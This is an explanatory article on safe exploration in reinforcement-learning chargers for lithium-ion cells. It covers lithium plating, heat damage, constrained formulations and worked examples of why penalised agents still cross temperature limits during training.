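# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning for battery charging

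## What is being learned when a battery charger learns by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts itself to raise later scores. In battery charging, the program, or agent, sets the charging current, and the score favours a quick charge. Park, Pozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fast Charging Control Strategy for Li-ion Batteries*, presented what they believed to be the first charger of this kind for lithium-ion cells with safety limits. Such an agent starts with no information about the cell and learns by applying currents and recording the results. Some of those currents will overheat the cell or drive its voltage too high. Safe exploration is the attempt to keep the cell within its temperature and voltage limits the whole time the agent is learning.

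### The cell and the usual way to charge it

A lithium-ion cell has two porous electrodes, the anode and the cathode, in a liquid that conducts ions. Charging moves lithium ions from the cathode to the anode, and discharging moves them back. Too much current deposits metallic lithium on the anode and heats the cell, which is why chargers have limits.

State of charge (SOC) is the fraction of a cell's present capacity that is filled, from 0 to 1. No sensor measures it directly. A charger can estimate it by adding up the current that has flowed in, but Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From state estimation to active intelligence* that this also adds up the sensor's errors. The estimate also drifts as the cell ages if the software keeps dividing by the capacity the cell had when new, and the error matters most near full and near empty.

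State of health (SOH) describes that ageing. *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (Yuan, Li and Zou, 2026) defines it as the cell's present capacity divided by its capacity when fresh, and puts the end of a car battery's useful life at an SOH of 75–80%. This definition leaves out the growth of internal resistance, which also comes with age and makes the cell run hotter at the same current.

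Engineers usually give the current relative to capacity, as a C-rate. In theory, a current of 1C fills an empty cell in one hour and 4C fills it in 15 minutes. For the 5 Ah cell that Yuan and colleagues simulate, 10 A is 2C. At an SOH of 0.8 the cell holds only 4 Ah, so 10 A is a harder charge, equivalent to 2.5C.

Terminal voltage is the voltage across the cell's two contacts. While the cell charges, it is above the resting voltage because pushing current through the cell's resistance takes extra voltage. One of the comparison controllers in Yuan and colleagues' study uses a very simple model of this, with a resistance of 0.060 ohms and a resting voltage that rises 0.5 V between empty and full. In this model, a 9 A current raises the terminal voltage 0.54 V above the resting voltage.

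Temperature is harder to measure because heat arises inside the cell, while the sensor usually sits on the outside. The core can be hotter than the surface reading, and Li and colleagues warn that surface sensors can miss internal hot spots. Many simulations ignore this difference. Park and colleagues used a model with one temperature for the whole cell, which rises with heat from charging and falls as the cell loses heat to the surrounding air.

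The battery management system (BMS) consists of the electronics that take these measurements and limit or cut the current. It normally measures only the terminal voltage, the current and a few temperatures, and has to estimate everything else.

The standard charging method is constant current, constant voltage (CC-CV). The charger applies a fixed current until the terminal voltage reaches its ceiling, then holds the voltage there while the current falls to a cut-off. The current must fall because the resting voltage rises with SOC. In the 0.060-ohm model, each further tenth of SOC raises the resting voltage by 0.05 V, which lowers the current allowed at the ceiling by about 0.8 A. *Data-Enabled Predictive Control for Fast Charging of Lithium-Ion Batteries with Constraint Handling* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes CC-CV as the most common protocol in industry, and Yuan and colleagues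 still treat it and its variants as the norm in 2026.

CC-CV requires someone to choose one current in advance for the whole first phase, and it does not take temperature into account. In a simulation in *Optimal Charging of an Electric Vehicle Battery Pack* (2019), the pack charged in 3,960 seconds at 1C, but most of its cells exceeded the temperature limit. At 0.85C every cell stayed within the limit, but charging took 4,360 seconds, about 10% longer. The lower current applied from the start, when the cells were still cool enough to charge faster. Zhang and colleagues, also working in simulation, report that a controller that handled the limits explicitly charged more safely and efficiently than CC-CV.

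CC-CV can also be too fast. In *An Algorithmic Safety VEST For Li-ion Batteries During Fast Charging* (2021), a simulated CC-CV charge reached 80% in 474 seconds by crossing limits that the method does not include, such as one on the conditions for lithium plating. A version that respected those limits took 580 seconds. A better charger may therefore be slower than CC-CV, and comparing charging times means little unless both methods kept the same limits.

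### Why the fastest charge runs along a limit

Park and colleagues state the task as a minimum-time problem. Choose the current $I(t)$ over the whole charge so as to

$$\min_{I(t)}\; t_f$$

subject to the physics of the cell and to

$$SOC(t_f)=SOC_{\text{ref}},\quad I_{\min}\le I(t)\le I_{\max},\quad V(t)\le V_{\max},\quad T(t)\le T_{\max}.$$

Here $t_f$ is when the cell reaches the target SOC. In their case, the cell charged from an SOC of 0.3 to 0.8, with currents between 0 and 1.8C and upper limits of 4.2 V and 47 °C.

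Suppose that at some moment the current, the voltage and the temperature are all below their ceilings. The charger could then have supplied a little more current, and the cell would now be fuller. So this was not the fastest charge. The argument suggests a simple rule, which Taghavian, Drummond and Johansson (2023), in *When are selector control strategies optimal for constrained monotone systems?*, write down for a general class of systems. For each limit, work out the current that would just reach it, and apply the smallest:

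$$I = \min\{I_{\max},\, I_V,\, I_T\}.$$

Control theorists call the resulting pattern "bang-ride", because the charger starts at full current and then rides one limit after another. The limit-respecting charge in the *VEST* simulation followed this pattern, reaching the plating limit first, then the limits on mechanical stress, temperature and voltage, in that order. With only a current limit and a voltage limit, the rule gives CC-CV, so the weakness of CC-CV is that it leaves out the other limits.

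This argument can fail, though, because current supplied now may use up room that the charger needs later. Taghavian and colleagues construct a two-step example in which the first input's delayed effect is larger than its immediate effect. Full input at the first step then forces the controller to reverse the input at the second, which is worse than waiting. For linear systems, they prove that this cannot happen if the effect of a brief pulse only fades with time. In *Bang-Ride Optimal Control* (2025), Shi, Sass and colleagues have since added further conditions and a small example where the rule is optimal for one set of parameters but not for another. *Model-free fast charging of lithium-ion batteries by online gradient descent* (2024) notes the weaker result that the best charge reaches the limits at some point, whatever the exact equations are, as long as more current always pushes the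 cell's state and the limited quantities upward.

In most charging problems, the better an agent gets at charging quickly, the more time it spends at the cell's operating limits.

### Why designers do not simply compute the answer

With a good model of the cell, a computer could in principle solve the minimum-time problem without an agent having to learn by trial and error. But good models take a lot of computation. The standard electrochemical one, the Doyle–Fuller–Newman model, uses coupled partial differential equations to describe how lithium moves through the electrodes and the liquid electrolyte. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a single optimisation on this model took 45 to 65 seconds. The charger that Yuan and colleagues designed sets a new current every 20 seconds,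 so such an optimisation would finish two or three decisions late.

Getting the model right is a harder problem than computing time, which is probably not the decisive objection. Shi and colleagues discuss a shortcut that simulates the cell once, switches from limit to limit as each becomes active, and runs orders of magnitude faster than an optimiser, but it still needs a correct model. Cells already differ when they leave the factory, and their parameters change afterwards. Measurements at the terminals often cannot determine a detailed model's parameters, so in Li and colleagues' view such a model can look more precise than the data justify. A simpler circuit model fitted at one temperature and age may still predict the voltage well while it misestimates how close the cell is to internal damage.

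A learned charger is meant to avoid this by working from measurements. Yuan and colleagues trained a small neural network that, once in use, needs only voltage, SOC and an estimate of SOH. Reinforcement learning is not the only way to work from measurements. Zhang and colleagues built a controller that also predicts the cell's behaviour from recorded data, and they criticise reinforcement learning as tedious to tune and hard to interpret. However, Park, Coppola, Yuan and their respective colleagues all trained their agents on simulated cells, so the agents' experience came from the electrochemical model that learning was supposed to replace.

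### The agent, its score and its noise

One charge, from the starting SOC to the target, is an episode. The agent divides it into short steps. At each step it receives the state, a list of numbers describing the cell, and sets the action, which here is the charging current.

Designers disagree about what the state should contain. Park and colleagues first tried all 61 internal variables of their simulated cell, then only SOC and temperature. *Balancing SoC in Battery Cells using Safe Action Perturbations* (2025) uses temperature, voltage and SOC. Yuan and colleagues leave out temperature because they assume a cooling system holds it steady. The choice matters for safety because an agent cannot respond to a quantity missing from its state.

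The reward is the agent's score for each step. In Park and colleagues' version, the agent loses 0.1 points every step, so it loses fewer points on a shorter charge. It also loses 100 points for each volt above the voltage ceiling and 5 for each degree above the temperature ceiling. Exceeding the temperature ceiling by one degree for one step therefore lowers the score as much as fifty steps of delay.

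The policy is the rule that turns the state into a current, and it is usually a neural network. What the agent tries to raise is the total reward from the present step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, r_{t+k}.$$

Park and colleagues' charger uses a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. The value function gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state if it follows its policy. The Q-function $Q(s,a)$ gives the expected total if the agent first applies current $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. For a warm, nearly full cell, $Q$ should be much lower for 1.8C than for 0.5C.

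Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm in Park and colleagues' charger, trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates $Q$, and DDPG corrects it after the fact by moving its estimate towards

$$y = r+\gamma\, Q'(s',\pi'(s')),$$

which is the reward that came in plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$. (The primes on $Q$ and $\pi$ mark slow-moving copies of the two networks, which keep the target from jumping about.) DDPG then adjusts the actor towards currents that the critic rates more highly.

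The method's weak point is that the actor will move towards any current the critic rates too highly. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3), the later algorithm that Yuan and colleagues chose, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics and smooths the target with a little noise. Yuan and colleagues say that these changes improve learning in practice but prove nothing about safety.

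None of this would work if the agent always applied the current it already rated best, since it would never find a better one. So during training the algorithm adds exploration noise:

$$a_t=\pi(s_t)+\mathcal N_t.$$

In Yuan and colleagues' settings, 15% of the currents are random at the start of training, and this share later falls to 2%. The other currents have noise added, with a standard deviation that starts at 1.25 A and never drops below 0.5 A, on a range of 0 to 10 A. On the 0.060-ohm model, an extra 1.25 A raises the terminal voltage by 0.075 V, which is harmless in the middle of the permitted voltage range but breaks the limit if the cell is already at its voltage ceiling.

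### Three meanings of "safe"

The minimum-time problem has limits in it, but the reward above only has prices for breaking them. To put the limits back, researchers use a constrained Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice with limits added. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, write it like this:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R\big(s_t,\mu_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_i(s_t)\le C_i\ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every } t.$$

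Here $\mu_\theta$ is the policy, a network with weights $\theta$. Each $\bar c_i$ is a safety signal, a quantity that the system can observe and must keep below a ceiling $C_i$. A charger like Park and colleagues' has two safety signals, voltage and temperature, with ceilings of 4.2 V and 47 °C.

Calling a learned charger safe may mean only that the finished policy stays within the limits. To test this, researchers train the agent, switch off the exploration noise and run some charges. This test doesn't measure how many cells the agent overheated during training.

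Or they may mean that the average cost of violations is low. Many methods for constrained problems give each violation a cost and limit its expected total,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

A limit on the average can still allow a large violation on a single charge. If we ignore the discount and the budget $d$ allows an average of 0.1 degrees of excess temperature per charge, ninety-nine charges that stay below the ceiling and one that ends 10 degrees over it would meet the budget exactly. Dalal and colleagues reject an earlier method because it kept the policy within its constraints only in expectation, while their applications needed safety in every state visited.

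The strictest demand is that the agent commits no violation at any step of training, starting with the first current it applies. Only this demand counts as safe exploration, because a charger can meet either of the weaker ones and still commit hundreds of violations while it learns. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, also distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, including the bad early ones.

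This goal may also be unachievable. Dalal and colleagues concede that it can be out of reach when an action has consequences far in the future, but they think it realistic for physical systems in which a correction takes effect within a step or a few, provided that the designer sets the limits with some margin. Voltage fits this description well because it responds almost immediately to a change in current, but temperature fits it less well because a cell that has warmed up stays warm for a while. Yang and colleagues add that the task is close to impossible with no prior knowledge of the system, since the agent could discover that an action is unsafe only by taking it. This is a problem for battery charging, where distrust of the available models was a large part of the reason for using learning.

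## Why is it a safety problem to push a real cell past its limits during learning?

An agent that pushes a real cell past a limit starts chemical reactions, whereas in a simulator it would only lose some points. Some of these reactions stop or even reverse once the current drops, but others permanently use up lithium or make a later fire more likely. The harm depends on which limit the agent crossed, by how much and for how long.

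### How charging plates lithium

In a healthy charge, lithium ions move into the gaps between the carbon layers of a graphite anode. Whether they keep doing so depends on the anode's voltage relative to metallic lithium, called the anode overpotential. *Onboard early detection and mitigation of lithium plating in fast-charging batteries* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) puts its normal range at 80 to 200 millivolts. If the overpotential falls below zero, lithium metal can form on the surface of the graphite instead.

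High current lowers the anode overpotential because forcing the ions in faster takes extra voltage. Cold slows the ions and the reaction at the surface, so the same current needs even more voltage. The voltage of a nearly full anode is also closer to zero to begin with. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Lithium‐Ion Battery Safety Evaluation by Quantifying Lithium Plating Degree*, built an extra electrode into their cells and recorded the anode's voltage falling gradually as the cell charged, then dropping below zero when they overcharged it.

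Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expansion Force‐Based Adaptive Multistage Constant Current Fast Charging with Lithium Plating Detection*, measured how these conditions combine. They charged cells with graphite anodes and nickel-manganese-cobalt (NMC) cathodes at constant current and recorded how hard the cells pressed outward as they swelled. Plated lithium takes up more room than lithium inside the graphite, so the force rises unusually fast once plating begins. The table gives the SOC at which they detected plating.

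| Charging current | SOC at 10 °C | SOC at 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8C | 0.628 | none listed |
| 1C | 0.535 | 0.684 |
| 1.5C | 0.400 | 0.472 |
| 2C | 0.213 | 0.265 |

At 20 °C, this cell could tolerate charging at 2C until it was about a quarter full. An agent that tries 2C early in the charge and observes no problem learns very little about whether that rate is safe later.

Huang and colleagues made small 70 mAh cells, also with graphite and NMC electrodes, and found no lithium plating at 1C or below but clear plating at 2C and 3C. At 3C, plating began when the cell had taken in only about 8% of its charge. The voltage never exceeded 4.2 V in these tests, the same limit that Park and colleagues gave their simulated charger. So an agent with only that voltage limit could plate lithium on every charge without recording a voltage violation.

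The damage also depends on how long the current stays too high. Huang and colleagues charged two more cells at 2C, stopped one 30 seconds after their sensor signalled plating and the other after 5 minutes, and opened both. The first had tiny lithium particles on the graphite. The second had mossy growths called dendrites, which cause most of the lasting damage. Yuan and colleagues' charger makes a decision every 20 seconds, so 30 seconds is less than two decisions and 5 minutes is fifteen. The two studies used different cells, but as a rough guide, a single random current that is too high probably produces particles at most, while a policy that keeps choosing too much current gives dendrites time to grow.

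Shen and colleagues regard plating at the particle stage as reversible, but only if the current falls a long way. In one test at 20 °C, they charged a cell at 1.75C until it was half full, past the SOC of 0.35 at which plating had started. Plating continued when they reduced the current to 1.5C. It stopped at 1C, but the force fell only at 0.5C, as lithium moved back into the graphite. An agent that reduces the current only slightly after a mistake may therefore keep damaging the cell.

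The lithium that doesn't move back either loses electrical contact with the anode, becoming "dead lithium", or reacts with the electrolyte. Both reduce the cell's capacity, and the loss can be quick. *Entropy Profiles for Li-Ion Batteries* describes an NMC/graphite cell that fell to an SOH of 77% after only six equivalent full cycles at 5 °C and 1.5C, and attributes the loss to irreversible plating, though as an assumption. One equivalent full cycle is the charge that passes in one complete charge and discharge. An SOH of 77% is already within the end-of-life range for a car battery, so at one full cycle a day this cell would have worn out within a week.

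Cold alone can make a safe charging current harmful. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with 200 mAh commercial cells, charging at 1C caused no lithium plating at 30 °C. At 0 °C, three cycles at 1C covered the whole anode in a thick layer of lithium.

### When heat is wear and when it is a hazard

Overheating does its everyday damage through the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI), a thin film that forms on the anode when the electrolyte first breaks down there. The film protects the anode from further breakdown, but it keeps growing. As it grows, it uses up lithium and raises the cell's resistance, as *Effect of Temperature on the Aging rate of Li Ion Battery* explains. Heat speeds this up. According to *Energy Sources and Thermal Management Technologies for Electric Vehicle Batteries*, modellers often describe the effect of temperature on ageing with an Arrhenius equation,

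$$k = A\,e^{-E_a/(RT)},$$

where $k$ is the reaction rate, $T$ the absolute temperature, $E_a$ the energy barrier to the reaction, $R$ the gas constant and $A$ a constant for that reaction. The rate rises smoothly with temperature, so nothing special happens to SEI growth at 45 °C.

Warmth also has the benefit of making plating less likely. *Nonintrusive thermal-wave sensor for operando quantification of degradation in commercial batteries* describes this trade-off for fast charging, and *Establishing a living systematic review of characterisation and parameter reporting* puts the balance point at about 25 °C for common electrolytes. Capacity loss tends to form a lopsided V when plotted against temperature. The real pattern is probably more complicated than a single Arrhenius curve, since *The importance of degradation mode analysis in parameterising lifetime prediction models* found that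 slower lithium diffusion in the cold can also speed up SEI growth.

Some cells tolerate moderate heat very well. *Understanding Degradation in Single-Crystalline Ni-Rich Li-Ion Battery Cathodes* reports that cells with a nickel-rich NMC811 cathode kept 91% of their capacity over 500 cycles at 25 °C and 92% at 40 °C when charged to 4.2 V. Cells charged to 4.3 V kept only 74% at 25 °C and 86% at 40 °C. In these cells, charging to an extra 0.1 V every cycle did far more harm than an extra 15 °C, though a protective additive on the cathode particles may have helped the warmer cells.

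Briefly exceeding a 45 °C limit once causes wear rather than a fire. Fire comes from thermal runaway, in which reactions inside the cell release heat faster than the cell can lose it, and the extra heat speeds up the reactions. In laboratory tests of materials from NMC622/graphite cells, *Study on the electrical-thermal properties of lithium-ion battery materials* found that the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI) decomposes at around 80 °C. The anode starts reacting with the electrolyte at 175 °C, and the cathode starts reacting later.

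Whole cells can start to heat themselves at lower temperatures. *Designing Nonflammable Liquid Electrolytes for Safe Li‐Ion Batteries* gives a range of 60–150 °C for the onset, and *Critical Perspectives on the Design of Polymeric Materials for Mitigating Thermal Runaway* starts the stage at 50 °C. Although 50 °C is close to 45 °C, the heating is very slow at first, around 0.02–0.05 °C per minute, and researchers measure it in a device that stops the cell from losing heat. At 0.02 °C per minute, the cell warms by 1.2 °C in an hour. *A multiscale X-ray CT study of degradation and safety behaviour* puts the start of runaway at 15 °C per minute, 750 times that rate. A healthy cell that reaches 46 °C for a minute and then cools is far from runaway.

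Earlier damage can shrink this margin. *Failure Mechanism and Thermal Runaway in Batteries during Micro-Overcharge Aging* tested cells after repeated slight overcharging. The cells that had failed began heating themselves at 55.8 °C, less than 9 degrees above Park and colleagues' 47 °C ceiling, while new cells had the highest onset temperature. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the onset temperature fell steadily as plating increased. An agent that repeatedly overcharges a cell slightly may only wear it each time, but still leave it much less able to survive later overheating.

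In *Thermal Safety Frontiers in Electrochemical Energy Storage*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2026) report that cells damaged by long exposure to moderate heat enter thermal runaway at a higher temperature than fresh ones, but reach it sooner once the process begins. A charger would then have less time to react.

Plating can also cause a fire through a short circuit. A thin porous film, the separator, keeps the electrodes apart. If a lithium dendrite grows through it, current can flow between the electrodes inside the cell and heat it. Li, Lai and colleagues treat internal short circuits as a common path to the final failure. However, Liu and colleagues found no punctured separators when they opened their cells, even those that had plated too much lithium to charge normally. Their cells had iron-phosphate cathodes and deliberately undersized anodes, so this result doesn't rule out punctures in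 other types of cell. It suggests that a cell can become much less thermally safe without a puncture, because plated lithium also reacts violently with the electrolyte.

Experimenting with high currents is most dangerous when something else is already heating the cell. In *Experimental Study of Thermal Runaway Process of 18650 Lithium-Ion Battery*, researchers applied 20 W of external heat to common cylindrical cells while charging them at different currents. The cells went into thermal runaway above 2.6 A and exploded above 10.4 A.

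### Why better measurement only partly helps

The two contacts of a commercial cell give only the difference between the cathode and anode potentials, so the agent can't use them to check that the anode overpotential stays above zero. A reading of 4.10 V could mean a cathode at 4.15 V and an anode at 0.05 V, which is safe, or a cathode at 4.05 V and an anode at −0.05 V, which means plating. Telling these apart requires a third, reference electrode inside the cell, like the one Liu and colleagues installed. Yuan and colleagues consider that impractical for commercial cells.

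Temperature sensors measure a cell's surface, which can differ in temperature from its core, and a pack has many more cells than sensors. In their review of battery management, Li and colleagues warn that pack averages can hide the weakest cell. The first reactions that lead to thermal runaway also tend to be small and local. *A Review of Failure Modes and Safety Strategies of Lithium‐Ion Batteries* notes that those at the anode often escape early detection.

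Pressure sensors look more promising. Huang and colleagues connected one to a program that cut the current from 1C to 0.2C when the pressure per unit of charge rose above the level seen in plating-free charging. With this control, the commercial cells that had plated heavily at 0 °C showed no plated lithium after three charges. Shen and colleagues used a similar signal to charge 50% faster without irreversible plating. This is good evidence that a charger can catch plating early. But both methods react only after plating has started, so an agent could use such a signal to cut a bad trial short, though not to avoid starting one. Shen and colleagues also say that the threshold needs fresh calibration for different electrode materials.

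Some of the damage also appears too late to trace to its cause with any sensor. Liu and colleagues repeatedly charged cells to between 1.15 and 1.5 times their normal capacity and used capacity loss to track plating. At 1.5 times, the cell failed by the eighth cycle, while at 1.25 times, the loss grew only moderately at first, then rose sharply after 30 cycles. If an agent receives a separate score for each charge, overcharges the cell during the third, and the capacity collapses around the thirty-third, the score for the third charge will not reflect the mistake.

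### A trial that nobody can undo

Reinforcement learning normally relies on returning to the same starting point after each episode, good or bad. A simulator can restore the cell exactly. With a real cell, the experimenter can restore the SOC and temperature by discharging it and letting it cool, but nobody can restore dead lithium or thin the SEI.

The damage also changes the cell while the agent is learning to charge it, and in the worst case ruins it. The same current is harder on a worn cell, so measurements from the first hundred charges are no longer accurate.

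Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) gave this problem an early formal treatment in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They noted that the standard guarantees for exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. Under that assumption, the agent can eventually recover from any mistake. They argue that most physical systems would break before an agent using ordinary exploration methods had learned much.

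Their alternative is to allow only exploration from which the agent could still get home. Let $s_0$ be the home state, $\pi_o$ the policy the agent uses to explore, and $T$ the moment when someone calls the exploration off. For a chosen safety level $\delta$, the exploring policy is safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ such that

$$\mathbb E_{\beta}\,\mathbb E^{P}_{s_0,\pi_o}\Big[\,\mathbb E^{P}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B_{s_0}]\Big]\ \ge\ \delta.$$

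Here $B_{s_0}$ is 1 if the agent gets home and 0 if it never does. The innermost expectation is the chance of getting home from $S_T$, the agent's state when it is recalled. The next expectation averages over the states the agent might have reached by exploring. The outermost expectation averages over $\beta$, the agent's beliefs about how the system works, where $P$ is one possible version of the system. At $\delta=0.98$, the agent accepts a 2% chance of being unable to return.

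A list of forbidden states can't replace this condition. Moldovan and Abbeel construct an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state but differ in what they do afterwards and how often. Plating also depends on duration, since charging at 2C for 5 minutes affects the cell very differently from charging at 2C for 30 seconds.

Planning with the average of the possible systems also fails. Suppose an agent's only way back is equally likely to be always open or always blocked. In the average model, each attempt has a 50% chance of success, so an agent that keeps trying will eventually get through. In reality, the agent has a 50% chance of being stuck forever. A charger that plans for the average cell could make the same error with a cell that is unusually prone to lithium plating.

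Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking their condition exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. They instead use the average model with a penalty for each uncertain transition, which is stricter than necessary but quick enough to compute. They tested this on a simulated Mars rover that could drive down slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, where it could collect no more data. The safe explorer, at $\delta=0.98$, reduced the uncertainty in its map by more than twice as much (7,680 against 3,214 on their entropy measure). With less caution, at $\delta=0.70$, the reduction was 35,975. Some caution helped the rover learn, but a great deal of caution limited how much it learned.

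A battery can't strictly meet this condition if its state includes SOH, because even gentle charging thickens the SEI slightly and the cell never returns exactly to where it started. A usable version would define home as a cool, resting cell that has lost no more than a set amount of capacity. People will disagree about what that amount should be. Yuan and colleagues, for example, accept that certain cells may not be able to charge at the required speed without some plating.

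*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper by Amodei and colleagues that helped define the field, lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems. The other four are harmful side effects, exploiting flaws in the reward, supervising systems too complex to check in full, and coping with unfamiliar conditions. As in battery charging, the exploration problem they describe is that an agent has to try actions it doesn't understand, and some of them may destroy or trap it. Later researchers built small test worlds around the same concern. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to reach its goal without irreversibly changing its surroundings.

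*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes the usual engineering safeguard, a programmed override. For instance, a helicopter that flies too low automatically climbs. Amodei and colleagues thought overrides worked well when only a few things could go wrong and the designers knew all of them. Battery charging nearly meets these conditions, because designers know the main hazards and a BMS can cut the current at a voltage or temperature limit. However, an ordinary BMS can't measure plating, even though designers know about it. The paper also warned that an agent that consistently follows one bad plan may do more harm than one that acts at random. In a battery, for example, a consistently bad charging plan can give dendrites several minutes to grow.

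### Why not sacrifice some cells?

The best objection to this argument is that cells are cheap. A company could let the agent ruin a few dozen, throw them away and keep the finished policy. If training took 300 charges and the agent wore out a cell every six charges, it would use up 50 cells. Six is a pessimistic figure taken from the cold-charging experiment above.

The objection is sound in a laboratory. Battery researchers routinely destroy cells, and most of the measurements in this section come from such tests. A small cell in a suitable test chamber can fail without hurting anyone if the laboratory can contain the fire and toxic gases. Safe exploration on test cells therefore mostly saves money and time, though whether agents trained on them work on other cells is a separate question.

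An agent learning in a customer's car would be experimenting on cells that the owner needs for years and can't swap out after a bad trial. It would also be risking more than the price of a single cell. Li, Lai and colleagues describe how one cell's thermal runaway can spread to its neighbours through conducted heat and hot ejected material until it destroys the whole unit. Wiring cells in parallel, they add, can make this spread considerably worse.

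The company could do all the exploring in the laboratory and install a fixed policy, but Yuan and colleagues warn that a fixed policy trained on one set of cell parameters could cause severe plating once the cell has aged. To prevent that, the company would have to sacrifice cells at many ages and temperatures in the laboratory, or let the charger keep adapting in the car.

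## Why does the learner cross the limits even when it is punished for doing so?

An agent that is penalized for overheating a cell can learn from the penalty only after it has overheated one. Even then, the penalty at first lowers only the value the agent assigns to the current it has just applied. If the mistake came several minutes earlier, the agent usually has to repeat it before the value of that earlier choice falls.

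### A charger with two temperatures and two currents

Q-learning is an older and simpler relative of DDPG that keeps its values $Q(s,a)$ in a table instead of a neural network. After each action it changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

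Suppose the cell is either cool or hot, and the agent can choose a low current or one twice as high. It keeps its choice until the charge ends or the cell turns hot. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step and 5 points for each degree over the temperature limit, the same penalties that Park and colleagues used. Once the cell is hot, the agent can limit how severe the crossing is but can't prevent it, because heat from the core is still moving to the surface.

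| State | Current | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Low | Full after 20 steps, no crossing | −2.0 |
| Cool | High | Hot after 5 steps | −0.5 |
| Hot | Low | Full after 10 more steps, 1 °C over for one step | −6.0 |
| Hot | High | Full after 5 more steps, 3 °C over for one step | −15.5 |

The best policy is to use the low current from the start, which scores −2.0. The best charge that passes through the hot state scores −6.5. The agent isn't given these scores. Its values all start at 0, and it always picks the current with the higher value, or the high current if the two are equal. To keep the arithmetic easy, let $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=1$, so that each new estimate replaces the old one.

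| Charge | Currents chosen | New values | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, then high | Cool/high −0.5; hot/high −15.5 | 3 °C over |
| 2 | Low | Cool/low −2.0 | Within limit |
| 3 | High, then low | Cool/high still −0.5; hot/low −6.0 | 1 °C over |
| 4 | High, then low | Cool/high −6.5 | 1 °C over |
| 5 onwards | Low | No change | Within limit |

On the fourth charge, the agent heated the cell even though it had already tried both currents in a hot cell and both had bad values. It did so because the high current in a cool cell still had a value of −0.5. The agent had last updated that value on the third charge, when it reached the hot state and had not yet tried the low current there, which still had its starting value of 0. The penalty changed the value of the decision that caused the crossing only when the agent made that decision again. With more states between the mistake and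 the crossing, the penalty would move back by one state on each pass.

None of these choices was random. Every reward in the example is negative, so the starting value of 0 is higher than anything the agent will ever experience. The agent therefore prefers currents it hasn't tried, including those that cross the limit. Park and colleagues' reward is never positive either, but a neural network starts with random values instead of exact zeros, so the effect there is less regular.

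A designer could start all the values at −20 instead. If the agent's first choice then happened to be the low current, it would never try anything else. It would stay safe, but on a better-cooled cell that could tolerate the high current throughout, it would need 20 steps for a charge that could take 10.

Designers normally use a much smaller learning rate, because single measurements are noisy. With $\alpha=0.1$, the same agent crosses the limit 13 times. The last crossing comes on the 47th charge, after 15 charges in a row without one. During those 15 charges, the agent's estimate of the low current's value keeps falling towards the true value of −2.0, until it drops below the high current's estimated value, which is still an overestimate. A run of charges without a crossing is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to respect a limit.

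Raising the penalty to 500 points per degree cuts the slow learner's crossings from 13 to 3. No penalty can reduce them further, because the learner still has to try each current in the hot cell and then pass through once more.

DDPG and TD3 can avoid some of the repetition because they store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them again. In the example, replaying the stored steps after the third charge would have carried the penalty back to the cool state and prevented the crossing on the fourth. It would not have prevented the crossings on the first and third charges, because the agent had no record of a hot cell's response until then. DDPG also adds a delay by using slow-moving copies of its networks. In Park and colleagues' settings, these copies move only 0.1% of the way towards the current networks at each update, so they take about 700 updates to cover half the distance.

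### What the noise adds

An agent with accurate values still crosses limits during training if the algorithm keeps adding noise to its currents. Suppose the policy chooses a current two standard deviations of noise below the one that would reach the limit. If the noise is Gaussian, it exceeds this margin with a probability of 2.3% on any one step. Over a charge of 150 steps with independent noise, the probability of at least one crossing is

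$$1-(1-0.0228)^{150}\approx 0.97.$$

At the 20-second interval that Yuan and colleagues use, 150 steps is a 50-minute charge. On average it would contain 3.4 crossings.

A wider margin reduces the risk quickly for one charge, but training takes many charges.

| Margin in standard deviations | Crossing on one step | Crossing in a 150-step charge | Crossing in 1,000 charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
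| 3 | 0.13% | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.004% | 4% |

The noise Yuan and colleagues use has a standard deviation of at least 0.5 A, so a margin of five standard deviations would be at least 2.5 A, a quarter of their current range. Early in training, when the standard deviation is 1.25 A, the margin would be 6.25 A. With margins this wide, the agent would spend much of its training far from the currents it needs to learn about.

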